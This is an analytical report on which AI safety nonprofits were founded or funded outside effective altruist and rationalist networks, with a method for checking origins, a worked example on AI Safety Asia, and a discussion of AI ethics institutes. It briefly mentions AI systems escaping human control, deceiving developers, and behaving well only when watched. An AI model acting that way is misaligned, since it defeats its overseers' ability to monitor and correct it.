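# AI safety nonprofits founded outside effective altruist and rationalist networks

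## Effective altruism, rationalism and the usual account of who founded AI safety

AI safety is the field that tries to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence. Nonprofits do much of this work, including research groups that test AI systems, programmes that train young researchers, policy institutes, and campaigns for slower development. Members of two overlapping communities, effective altruism and the rationalist community, started many of the best-known nonprofits, and donors close to those communities fund much of their work. Supporters and opponents alike often treat the whole field as the two communities' creation. That may be right, but checking it requires looking at who founded and funded each organization.

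### Two communities and a funder

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and act on their conclusions through donations, careers or new organizations. Oxford academics named it in 2011. The movement's introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, lists four principles: some actions do far more good than others, which should guide effort; distant strangers, animals and future people count too; people should look for the truth rather than defend a position; and every choice means leaving other things undone. None of these mentions AI, and according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, global health and poverty dominated early surveys of the community. The community took up AI through a rule of thumb for choosing causes, which favours problems that are large, solvable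 and neglected. A catastrophe from AI would be very large, and few people were working on the problem. It would also affect every later generation, which matters greatly to longtermists, the people in and around EA who consider improving the long-term future a key moral priority.

The rationalist community grew up around blogs, especially LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, launched in 2009. Its founding texts are his essays on how to reason well, including how to weigh evidence with probabilities and notice one's own biases. AI was a rationalist topic from the start, as Yudkowsky had been writing about it for years before LessWrong existed.

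Effective altruism (EA) and the rationalist community share many people. In 2014, 39% of respondents to EA's community survey had first heard of EA through LessWrong, though by 2024 the share had fallen to single digits. Some rationalists do not regard themselves as effective altruists, and vice versa. Neither group keeps a membership roll, and EA's own definition is too broad to sort people. *Effective altruism in depth* counts anyone who applies the principles to find better ways of helping others, which would include a careful founder who had never heard of EA. This report therefore uses a narrower definition. An organization is EA-linked if at least one founder had a documented tie to EA or the rationalist community when it began, and outside-founded if no such tie is on record.

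The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook (GiveWell, 2017). It formally became independent in June 2017, but its communications director writes in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) that for most of its history the staff worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". So for a decade the field's main source of grants was in effect one couple's fortune. That has begun to change. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports moving more than $100 million from other donors in 2024 and over twice as much in 2025, across all its causes. The same announcement claims that the organization "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security, beginning in 2015.

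### From MIRI to Open Philanthropy

Campos and Schiff tell the usual story in some detail in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. According to his OECD profile page, Siméon Campos founded the AI safety nonprofit SaferAI and co-founded EffiSciences, which trained people in responsible AI. This experience is a reason to trust him on how the sector works, but people further from its centre might tell the story differently.

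The usual account begins in 2000, when Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, also lists Brian and Sabine Atkins as founders. MIRI first aimed to bring about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. According to Campos and Schiff, its staff concluded around 2005 that such a machine might do people great harm or even cause human extinction, and they turned to preventing that.

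The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to human existence, including AI. Campos and Schiff date the founding to 2003, but the *Timeline* gives the correct year. Bostrom had long talked with MIRI's people on mailing lists about topics including transhumanism, a movement that welcomes the prospect of a "post-human" future. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew on ideas from both institutes and brought them to a wide audience. Both institutes held that aligning a very capable AI with human values was an extremely hard technical problem, and that progress would probably speed up sharply at some point. Funding came from a small circle of private donors, chiefly Peter Thiel and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn.

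In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a young nonprofit co-founded by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, and helped to start OpenAI, which was then also a nonprofit. Campos and Schiff regard these newcomers as less tied to MIRI's culture. They date the shift towards EA to 2015 and 2016, and name three people who represented it: the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who each led OpenAI's safety team for a time, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. This group was less pessimistic than MIRI, thought the technical problems were more tractable and expected AI to improve gradually. It therefore made sense to them to experiment on the AI systems of the time and to work closely with the companies that built them.

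Karnofsky's AI risk grant programme began in 2016, and by 2023 Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million. The grants supported MIRI and FHI, paid for fellowships, conferences and university research, and allowed new organizations to start. Christiano left OpenAI to set up the Alignment Research Center, which later incubated a second nonprofit to evaluate companies' models. Hostile writers give much the same chronology. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* also says Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016, and adds that 80,000 Hours, EA's careers-advice organization, called existential risk from AI the world's most pressing problem.

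MIRI should not count as an exception, even though it was founded in 2000, nine years before LessWrong and eleven years before the name "effective altruism" existed. Strictly speaking, its founders had no tie to either community at the time. But Yudkowsky, one of those founders, went on to create the rationalist community, so MIRI is more an origin of that community than an outsider to it.

A more serious limit is that Campos and Schiff cover only actors who work on extreme AI risks "through and with private philanthropy". That definition excludes a university group that lives on government grants and a volunteer collective with no donors. Their history can therefore show how the philanthropic core of the field came about, but not that this core is nearly the whole field. The nonprofits in their narrative are also all American or British.

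Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the broader claim that EA is a small part of global health or animal welfare work but "dominates the AI safety ecosystem", in part because effective altruists took up the problem so early. One of its examples is METR, the evaluation nonprofit that grew out of Christiano's centre and hired people who had worked at Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. Transformer, a publication about AI, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder, so its criticism is hard to dismiss as an opponent's. But METR is at the centre of the network, and examples like it are little evidence of how much of the field lies outside.

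### What critics make of it

Critics mostly accept this history but dislike what it describes. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru made the best-known attack in November 2022, the month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and wiped out the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of EA's largest donors. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) charged that EA's ideology was "driving the research agenda" in artificial intelligence and creating a race to proliferate harmful systems in the name of safety. Her charge is about influence, so it could be true even if outsiders had founded most of the nonprofits, as long as those groups worked on problems that effective altruists had chosen.

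The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson objected instead to the field's narrowness. Their editorial in *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued for a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it. It also described the field as a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff quote the phrase and concede much of the criticism, which they trace partly to the rationalists' influence on the sector. But people can acquire a shared culture after they join a field, so a founder with no earlier tie to EA may read the same forums as everyone else five years later.

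Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, bases her argument on who funded the field. She first estimated that half a billion dollars had built it. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that by November 2025 her estimate was more than $1 billion. She traced much of the money to a few donors: Moskovitz, by far the largest, who gave through Open Philanthropy, along with Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the "ecosystem" of groups worried about AI is top-down and not a grassroots movement. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, used her research to argue that propaganda money had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI.

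Sacks's version goes well past the evidence. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA and defends it, pointed out to Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. Weiss-Blatt's argument is harder to answer, since the donors are real and the sums are large. Yet her map of the ecosystem includes hundreds of university labs, nonprofits and blogs that use similar language but do not necessarily coordinate. Grant totals show who funded the groups, but calling them "top-down" would also require evidence that they would not have existed without the donors, or that the donors' friends set them up.

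### What the account leaves out

People outside both communities worried about AI long before 2000. The *Timeline* lists the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 about the moral and technical consequences of automation, and I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" that would end well only if the machine stayed docile enough to control. In 2004 the legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risk from artificial general intelligence at some length in a book on catastrophes, and MIRI later remarked that his analysis appeared independent of Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. In 2005 academics met at a symposium of the main American AI association to define a field of machine ethics, the study of what values machines should act on.

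The articles and books of Wiener, Good and Posner count considerably against the usual account as a history of ideas, but less so as a history of nonprofits, because none of the three left an AI safety organization behind. Universities later founded centres such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the Stanford Center for AI Safety. But David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded worries about alignment as "very fringe", and a university centre can still owe its existence to EA money. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for example, opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy.

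Accounts differ on who founded CHAI. Transformer presents it as the work of an established academic, the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Effective altruism in depth* lists it among the movement's achievements and credits Russell "and others inspired by effective altruism". Members of a movement tend to claim successes for it, and this phrase is too vague to establish who had what ties to effective altruism in 2016.

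The usual account also gives little coverage to the rest of the world. When the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including China, signed the closing declaration. The signatures don't show who runs those countries' nonprofits, but they make it risky to assume that concern about AI exists only where EA has a following. A search limited to San Francisco, Oxford and London would miss any group that formed elsewhere for its own reasons.

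Who counts as a founder of AI safety also depends on how the field is defined. *Narrow* definitions cover only severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI, while *wide* ones add present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. The philosophy paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds a tension between the simple idea that AI safety means preventing any harm from AI and the habit among the field's researchers and organizations of describing their goal in terms of future catastrophe. Defining the field by future catastrophe excludes many of the organizations least likely to have EA founders.

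### The claim to be tested

The usual account makes two claims that people tend to conflate. The first is that nearly all AI safety nonprofits were founded by people linked to effective altruism. A few exceptions would not refute this claim, but it would be false if they made up a sizeable share of the field.

The second claim is that nearly all AI safety nonprofits depend on donors with ties to EA or the rationalist community. An organization's first funders may differ from its current ones, and a funder's independence needs close checking. Coefficient Giving has said that Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advise AI safety donors independently of it. Longview is a separate organization, but Transformer counts it as EA-affiliated, and Coefficient Giving gave it early operating support. A nonprofit funded by both Coefficient Giving and Longview would still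 depend on EA-linked money.

The founders and funders of an AI safety nonprofit can come from different networks. People outside effective altruism and rationalism can start a group and then apply to Coefficient Giving because few other foundations fund such work, and effective altruists can start one that later wins government contracts.

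## How to check where an organization came from

Checking an organization's origins takes five steps: listing its founders, reading what each of them had done before, finding its original funding sources, finding its current ones, and looking at its board. The order matters because EA-linked donors fund so many AI safety groups that a checker who starts with the grants will often find a tie immediately and stop before learning anything about the founders.

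### The founders

The list of founders should come from a record made close to the founding date, such as a launch announcement, an early funding application or an archived copy of the first website. Current websites are less reliable because they may list an early employee as a co-founder or omit a founder who left after a quarrel. Registration papers give a firm date, but the signers may be lawyers, or local residents who signed to meet a legal requirement, rather than founders.

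The next step is to read each founder's history up to that date. Professional biographies list employers, degrees and board seats, but people write them for a particular audience and may leave out the EA group they ran as students. Posts on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, EA's main discussion site, are dated, so they are good evidence of who was taking part before an organization began. However, many users of these forums write under pseudonyms. The charity Giving What We Can publishes a list of people who have signed its pledge to give away a tenth of their income, though some sign anonymously.

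A tie should mean a role or a commitment: a job at an EA organization, running a local group, a pledge, or regular writing on one of the communities' sites. Sometimes one line is enough to establish a tie. For example, AI Safety Hong Kong describes Kenneth Chan, a member of its team, as managing director of Effective Altruism Hong Kong. If he also helped found AI Safety Hong Kong, the group is EA-linked and no further checking is needed.

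### The money

Grant databases are the quickest way to find out who funded an organization's founding. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, its databases hold the "vast majority" of its grants, usually added within a few months of the award. Coefficient Giving leaves out a few grants because publishing them could endanger the grantee or hamper its work, and it sometimes groups similar grants in one entry. EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, lists the fund, project, grantee and amount for its public grants only.

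A small group may not appear in such lists under its own name because it is not a legal entity. It works under a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives money on its behalf, usually for a fee. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Jaan Tallinn on grants, lists the "receiving charity" in a separate column. The $200,000 it recommends for AI Safety Camp, a training programme, goes to a sponsor called Ashgro, so a search of tax records for AI Safety Camp could easily miss that money.

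Tax filings are slower to appear but harder to embellish. All but the smallest American charities file a yearly return, Form 990, which gives their income, their directors and the larger grants they made. The public version normally omits donors' names, so it is better to search the returns of private foundations, which must list their grants. Charities with an income of $50,000 or less can file a short notice instead, so the filings often contain little about a small group's first year. Launch announcements can fill the gap, though founders choose which donors to thank in them.

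The same records for the latest year show an organization's current funding, but the money may have passed through intermediaries. In a July 2021 report on the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues noted $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A nonprofit with grants from both funds might therefore list two funders even though much of its income came from Tallinn. Crowdfunding sites cause similar confusion. On Manifund, for example, donors choose which projects to support, so the relevant name is the donor's rather than the site's.

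The board comes last because it is the weakest guide to origins. A funder's employee may have joined it years after the founding, as a result of a grant. A list of directors is good evidence of who controls an organization now, because directors can usually dismiss the chief executive.

### How the check goes wrong

The most common mistake is to conclude that an organization had no ties to these networks because a search found none. EA Funds made public reports optional for its grantees in 2021. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 327 grantees of the Long-Term Future Fund over the previous sixteen months, of whom 52 had asked for no public report. Those 52 received $1.41 million, about 11% of the total. Roughly one grantee in six would therefore be missing from the fund's published reports for that period, so an organization's absence from them is only weak evidence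 that it received no grant.

The opposite mistake is to treat a later grant as a founding tie. Tallinn's 2025 list includes $170,000 for a laboratory at Cornell University, which opened in 1868, so the grant clearly doesn't show that rationalists founded Cornell. The same inference is more tempting for a young nonprofit, but no better supported. EleutherAI, a research group started by volunteers, later received a grant from Open Philanthropy, which is evidence only about its funding.

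A single forum post or conference visit is also poor evidence of membership. People go to EA conferences to find jobs, recruit staff or argue with effective altruists. Even volunteering for an EA group doesn't necessarily make someone an effective altruist. *State of the East and Southeast Asian EAcosystem* (Siddiqui, Lau and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the movement's groups in the region, lists eleven volunteers for EA Indonesia, plus two "non-EA volunteers".

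Some founders once called themselves effective altruists but no longer do, and the collapse of FTX gave them a good reason to stop. A tie counts if it existed when the organization was founded, even if the founder now rejects the label. Old posts and archived biographies are the best way to find such ties.

The definition makes larger founding teams more likely to count as EA-linked, because one founder with a tie is enough. Suppose that one in five potential founders had a tie and that teams formed at random. A lone founder would have a 20% chance of being EA-linked, but a team of three would have a 49% chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.8³). The effect is smaller in practice because real teams form among friends and colleagues, but it does not disappear. A careful checker will therefore note how many founders had ties as well as the overall result.

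### Four possible results

The findings reduce to four codes.

| Result | Founders | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Outside-founded and outside-funded | Earlier careers on record, no tie | Less than a fifth from EA-linked donors |
| Outside-founded but EA-funded | Earlier careers on record, no tie | A fifth or more from EA-linked donors |
| EA-linked | At least one had a tie | Any source |
| Not determinable | No tie found, but the record has a serious gap | Any source |

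An organization meets the funding threshold if at least a fifth of either its founding money or its current money came from EA-linked sources. The threshold is arbitrary, but a nonprofit that lost a fifth of its income would usually have to cut staff or programmes. The test for donors is the same as for founders, so a fund is EA-linked if the people who supply or direct its money have documented ties.

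The code "not determinable" is for cases where missing information could be mistaken for evidence of independence. A founder with twenty documented years in banking and no sign of EA ties is a reasonable candidate for an outsider, but a founder with no record before the launch is not, and one such founder is enough to leave the whole organization's origin in doubt. The code "EA-linked" ignores funding, because an EA-linked group still fits the usual account of who founded the field, however much government money it receives.

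### A worked example: AI Safety Asia

AI Safety Asia began in 2024 and works on AI governance through research, training and meetings of officials and experts. It reports that it has engaged more than 2,000 AI governance professionals in 16 Asian countries (AI Safety Asia, 2026).

Even identifying the founders takes some work, because the sources disagree. The earliest record is *SEA Observatory*, Shi Hao Lee's request on Manifund for money to build a public database of Southeast Asian AI policy. It is undated but must come from the autumn of 2024, because the minimum sum would have funded the project for two months, "until the end of 2024". Lee, then the organization's technical lead, names two co-founders, Lyantoniette Chua and Edward Tsoi. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a joint report with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank,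 names the same two. It lists Supheakmungkol Sarin only as executive director, as does the programme for the launch event, Brookings' *AI safety governance in Southeast Asia* (2025). Yet two profiles of Sarin call him a co-founder. He may have joined early and received the title later, or the other lists may have left it out. It is safest to check all three people.

Sarin has the fullest record. According to Tech Policy Press' *Supheakmungkol Sarin*, he grew up in Cambodia after the genocide and earned a doctorate at Waseda University in Japan. At Google he led work on inclusive AI, including technology for 35 languages with few digital resources. He then headed the World Economic Forum's work on data and AI, where he helped set up its AI Governance Alliance. The Org's *Supheakmungkol Sarin* also lists a consultancy at the World Bank. Neither profile mentions effective altruism or the rationalists.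 He was also president of the Internet Society's San Francisco Bay Area chapter. Both communities are strong in the Bay Area, but living near them does not count as a tie to them.

Tsoi came from business and charity work in Hong Kong. In 2011, as a student, he went to the Thai border to teach young refugees from Myanmar. Li's *Tuning In* describes how he and Rose Tsui then set up a charity, Connecting Myanmar. The World Economic Forum's *Tsoi Mang Hin* records that he later ran the Asia-Pacific business of a large startup and sat on the board of Amnesty International Hong Kong. Connecting Myanmar runs a cash transfer project, but this doesn't by itself tie him to effective altruism. Effective altruists favor cash transfers, but governments and aid agencies used them well before the movement was named in 2011, the year Tsoi began his charity work.

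Chua's earlier career is the missing information, since her biography in the Brookings report lists her posts at AI Safety Asia and nothing before them. The regional survey by Siddiqui and colleagues, who knew the local EA groups well, names none of the three founders, which is weak evidence that they didn't come from those groups. (A search by surname would turn up Yi-Yang Chua, a different person.) But the compilers also removed people and organizations that preferred not to be public, so the founders' absence is not conclusive.

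AI Safety Asia had contact with EA circles soon after it began. *AI Safety Asia and DOST presents Virtual Roundtable on Asia's Perspective*, an October 2024 notice from the Philippine government research agency DOST-ASTI, gives its purpose as "reducing catastrophic AI risks" and lists WhiteBox Research, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, as a supporter of the event. Grant records in Longterm Wiki's *One year of 2.32 FTE salary split across five* show that Brian Tan received money for both EA Philippines and WhiteBox. The Brookings report has contributors from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, both well inside the EA and rationalist network, as well as officials from Singapore, Cambodia and Brunei. None of this shows that a founder had a tie to that network in 2024, because a new group in a small field would probably meet the same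 people whatever its origins.

The funding is slightly better documented. In the autumn of 2024, Lee reported receiving $300 for web hosting from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. He asked Manifund's donors for about $120,000 and raised nothing. He also planned to include the project in a larger application to Open Philanthropy, but that doesn't show that it received a grant. The first large sum on record was $110,000, committed for twelve months in 2025 by Luminate, a foundation established by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam that has no particular connection with EA. A search for "AI Safety Asia" among grantees' names could miss this grant, because Luminate's entry for it, *DotAsia Foundation*, is named after the organization that received the money.

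AI Safety Asia applied for a Manifund grant with its proposal *AI Crisis Convening at India AI Impact Summit 2026*. It asked for $60,000, half of it for staff and contractors, to hold a session on how governments should handle AI emergencies that cross borders. With about $100,000, it would also help host a reception for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio. It received the full $100,000, and both events took place in February 2026.

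All of the money came from one donor, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors. Its Manifund profile, *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, does not name them, but the man who runs the fund has clear EA ties. Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang* says that he spent a decade "earning-to-give", the EA practice of taking a well-paid job in order to donate the proceeds. An older Manifund profile, *@JueYan*, lists a seat on the board of Rethink Priorities, which surveys the EA community, and a role making grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By the test for donors, this is EA-linked money.

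It makes up a little under half of the $210,300 on record, which is unlikely to be the organization's whole income. The Brookings report names at least eight people then at AI Safety Asia, and Lee had budgeted $50,000 a year for each full-time post, so eight posts would cost $400,000 a year. Either many of these people were part-time or unpaid, or other donors were paying. The board can't be checked from the March 2026 announcement, which names a chief strategy officer but no directors.

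AI Safety Asia is therefore classified as "not determinable", though "outside-founded but EA-funded" is the most likely answer. Sarin and Tsoi both appear to be outsiders, and a sizeable part of the known funding is EA-linked. A dated account of what Chua did before 2024 would settle whether all the founders were outsiders. If it showed a tie, the organization would count as EA-linked, regardless of the other two founders' backgrounds.

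## Whether AI ethics institutes count as AI safety organizations

Few people would question including AI Safety Asia on a list of AI safety nonprofits, since it has "safety" in its name. The AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) are better documented but harder to classify. All three study harms from AI, but they usually call their work AI ethics, and grant databases can't settle whether to include them. Their founders and the foundations that funded their first years had no known ties to effective altruism (EA), so leaving them out makes the field look much more like EA's creation.

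### Where ethics ends and safety begins

Campos and Schiff trace AI ethics to older work on the ethics of engineering, computing and robots. They write that its main concerns from the 2000s to 2020 included autonomous weapons, job losses and algorithmic bias, in which systems treat some groups worse than others. The field that developed around MIRI and Open Philanthropy focuses on severe or catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, cyberwarfare and AI systems that escape human control. It also relies more on technical research into how models work and how reliably they behave.

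AI ethics and AI safety overlap a good deal. Campos and Schiff write that people in both fields may share concerns about privacy, manipulation, deception, misinformation and human rights, and may support independent audits of AI systems. They also warn that any such summary of the two fields will misdescribe many of the people and organizations involved.

Both the narrow and wide definitions of AI safety cover testing whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen, but only the wide one covers testing whether hiring software rejects qualified women. The narrow definition may also cover testing whether a model deceives its users, if the tester is worried about a system that hides its aims from its developers rather than about consumer fraud.

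### AI Now

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker launched AI Now at New York University in November 2017. Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker led Google's Open Research Group, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. Both already had long public careers, and neither had a documented tie to EA or the rationalists.

The Ford Foundation approved $250,000 in October 2017 for a post at AI Now on artificial intelligence and civil rights. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, a profile from a conservative watchdog, also lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind as past funders, though it misdates the institute's formation to 2007. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, so DeepMind's funding was corporate money rather than EA money, even though Yudkowsky had introduced the company's founders to Peter Thiel, their first investor, according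 to Campos and Schiff.

The AI Now Institute became independent in mid-2022 and stopped taking corporate donations. The Ford Foundation then gave it $575,000 in core support for 2023 to 2025, a grant the foundation lists under Aspiration, AI Now's fiscal sponsor at the time. In November 2025, the institute's website listed 14 people, of whom seven were regular staff, four were advisers, two were fellows and one was a journalist in residence.

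Safety was part of AI Now's programme from the start. An early description, preserved in LittleSis' *AI Now Institute* entry, lists "safety and critical infrastructure" among four research areas and calls for new ways to "measure, audit, analyze, and improve" AI systems. By 2025 the team included an adviser on safety and security, a national security fellow, and Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, as chief AI scientist. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that the debate about AI and biological weapons had drawn attention away from the existing danger of commercial models being used in military surveillance and targeting. People who work on catastrophic risk would find the subject familiar but would probably rank these dangers differently.

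### The Ada Lovelace Institute and DAIR

The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity endowed by the carmaker William Morris in 1943, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in London in 2018 with £5 million over five years. Partners including the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, helped plan it. Checking whether the founder has ties to EA is unusually easy, because Nuffield was established 68 years before the movement got its name. The institute has grown to a few dozen staff and is the largest of the three.

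Of the AI ethics institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute does the work closest to that of AI safety groups. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), written with the charity DataKind UK, distinguished several meanings of auditing an algorithm, such as a bias audit, which tests a system's outputs for unfair patterns, and a regulatory inspection, which checks whether the whole system complies with the law. *Under the radar?* (2024) examined evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. It concluded that these tests are useful but cannot establish on their own that a model is safe, partly because laboratory results may not carry over to real use and partly because developers can game the tests. Evaluators with a background in effective altruism share these concerns.

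Timnit Gebru founded DAIR in December 2021, a year after she left Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. DAIR started with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. It has roughly a dozen researchers and fellows, who have studied subjects such as the working conditions of people who label data for AI companies.

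Gebru's best-known audit, *Gender Shades* (2018), predates DAIR. She and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, and found that they misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), which Gebru wrote with the philosopher Émile Torres, bears more directly on advanced AI. It argues that artificial general intelligence can't be properly tested for safety, because engineers can test a product only against a defined purpose and such a machine is meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres are both strong critics of the people who usually make claims about the safety of artificial general intelligence.

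### The money behind AI ethics

AI ethics has had large donors of its own since 2017, when a group of them set up the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay's founder, each gave $10 million. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each, according to Fortune's *LinkedIn and eBay founders launch $27 million fund to tackle AI ethics* (2017). The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) puts the total at $26 million, but it omits Pallotta from its list of donors, which would account for the difference.

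MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* reports that $5.9 million of the fund's first $7.6 million went to its two anchor institutions, the Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Seven other organizations shared the remaining $1.7 million, an average of about $243,000 each. They included AI Now, for a project on bias, data collection and healthcare, and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, for work on interpretability, the problem of explaining how an AI system reaches its results. Researchers on catastrophic risk regard interpretability as one of their core subjects.

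A much larger effort, Humanity AI, began in October 2025. Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, pledged $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* describes two channels for the money: "aligned" grants, which each foundation makes from its own budget, and a shared pool that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. It does not specify how much will go through each channel.

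The pool's known commitments are far smaller than the pledge. On May 12, 2026 (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026), the partners announced just over $18 million, but only $8 million of it had recipients. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists 12 grantees. Ten received $500,000 each, including AI Now and DAIR, and the other $3 million went to a public education programme led by the research group Data & Society with the Digital Public Library of America.

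The partners kept the remaining $10 million for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) launched on September 10 with a deadline of October 21. By early December, it had announced no winners. Grants will range from $75,000 to $1 million, and Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* includes audits and evaluations in the technical work it will fund. However, projects must come from affected communities and concern education, labour or culture, which leaves out security, one of the five original priorities. Pure research is also ineligible. A nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities would therefore have little reason to apply.

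Aligned grants may matter more to such groups. In February 2026 MacArthur announced $10 million in aligned grants, including $2 million for AI Now's work on national security, according to the foundation's *$10 million to advance AI by and for people*. That $2 million is four times AI Now's grant from the pool. MacArthur's grants and the pool's commitments total about $28 million, less than 6% of the pledge. Aligned grants from the other nine foundations would raise that total.

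None of these foundations is an EA funder, though their money also reaches other parts of the field. Luminate, also an Omidyar foundation, supported AI Safety Asia. The Chronicle reports that Omidyar Network took a stake in Anthropic, the AI company led by Dario Amodei, in 2024 to help keep it to its ethical commitments. The stake doesn't make Omidyar Network EA-linked, but it shows that donors on the ethics side take an interest in the companies at the centre of the safety debate.

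### The case for counting them

The best reason to count the institutes is that they do much of the same work as groups focused on catastrophic risks. Both need to decide what to test an AI system for, get access to it, run the test and persuade a regulator to care about the result. These tasks are similar whether the feared harm is a wrongful arrest or a cyberattack. The policy aims overlap too. A law that gave independent auditors access to companies' models would help both AI Now and the groups that evaluate models for catastrophic risks, and an official drafting it could reasonably consult both.

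People who study the field, and not only critics who want effective altruism's share of it to look smaller, have used a wide definition of AI safety that includes AI ethics institutes. A 2025 tally of AI safety staff, for example, includes AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The wide definition is also closer to ordinary English, in which a car with faulty brakes is unsafe even if it endangers only its passengers.

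It is also arguably unfair to define AI safety by effective altruists' own priorities, because some of their apparent dominance would then result from the definition.

### The case against

This argument leaves out a practical use of the narrow definition. A donor who wants to know how many people are working to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI gets the wrong number if it includes people who study credit scoring. Credit scoring may well deserve the money more, but it is a different problem. AI Now's grant from Humanity AI's pool is for research on labour, climate and government. In its launch statement, the coalition gave driverless cars and automated lending decisions as examples of what it meant by security.

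Shared methods are also limited evidence that AI ethics institutes count as AI safety organizations. An audit like *Gender Shades* compares error rates across groups of people, which works because the system's errors show up in ordinary testing. An evaluator who suspects that a model behaves well only when it is being watched needs different techniques.

In a count of AI safety organizations, what an institute does matters more than what its founder calls it. Founders' views are still a reason to hesitate over some institutes, mainly DAIR. Gebru, who founded it, has attacked EA's influence on AI research. In March 2023, she and three of her co-authors on a paper about language models responded to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They objected that the letter focused on imagined future dangers and ignored the people AI was already harming. Counting DAIR would therefore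 place her in a field whose priorities she rejects. This concern applies less to AI Now, which uses "Safety and Security" in a job title, and to the Ada Lovelace Institute, which writes freely about AI safety.

The most serious difficulty is deciding where to stop. If DAIR counts because it works on present harms, then so might Humanity AI's other grantees, including Kinfolk Tech, which uses art and technology to change how people remember the past, and Student Defense, which is writing guidance on AI for colleges. Suppose a narrow list has 20 organizations, two of them founded by outsiders (10%). Adding the three institutes makes it five out of 23 (22%). Adding the rest of Humanity AI's 12 grantees, and assuming that outsiders founded them all, makes it 15 out of 33 (45%). The outsiders' share would more than quadruple only because the definition of a safety organization had widened.

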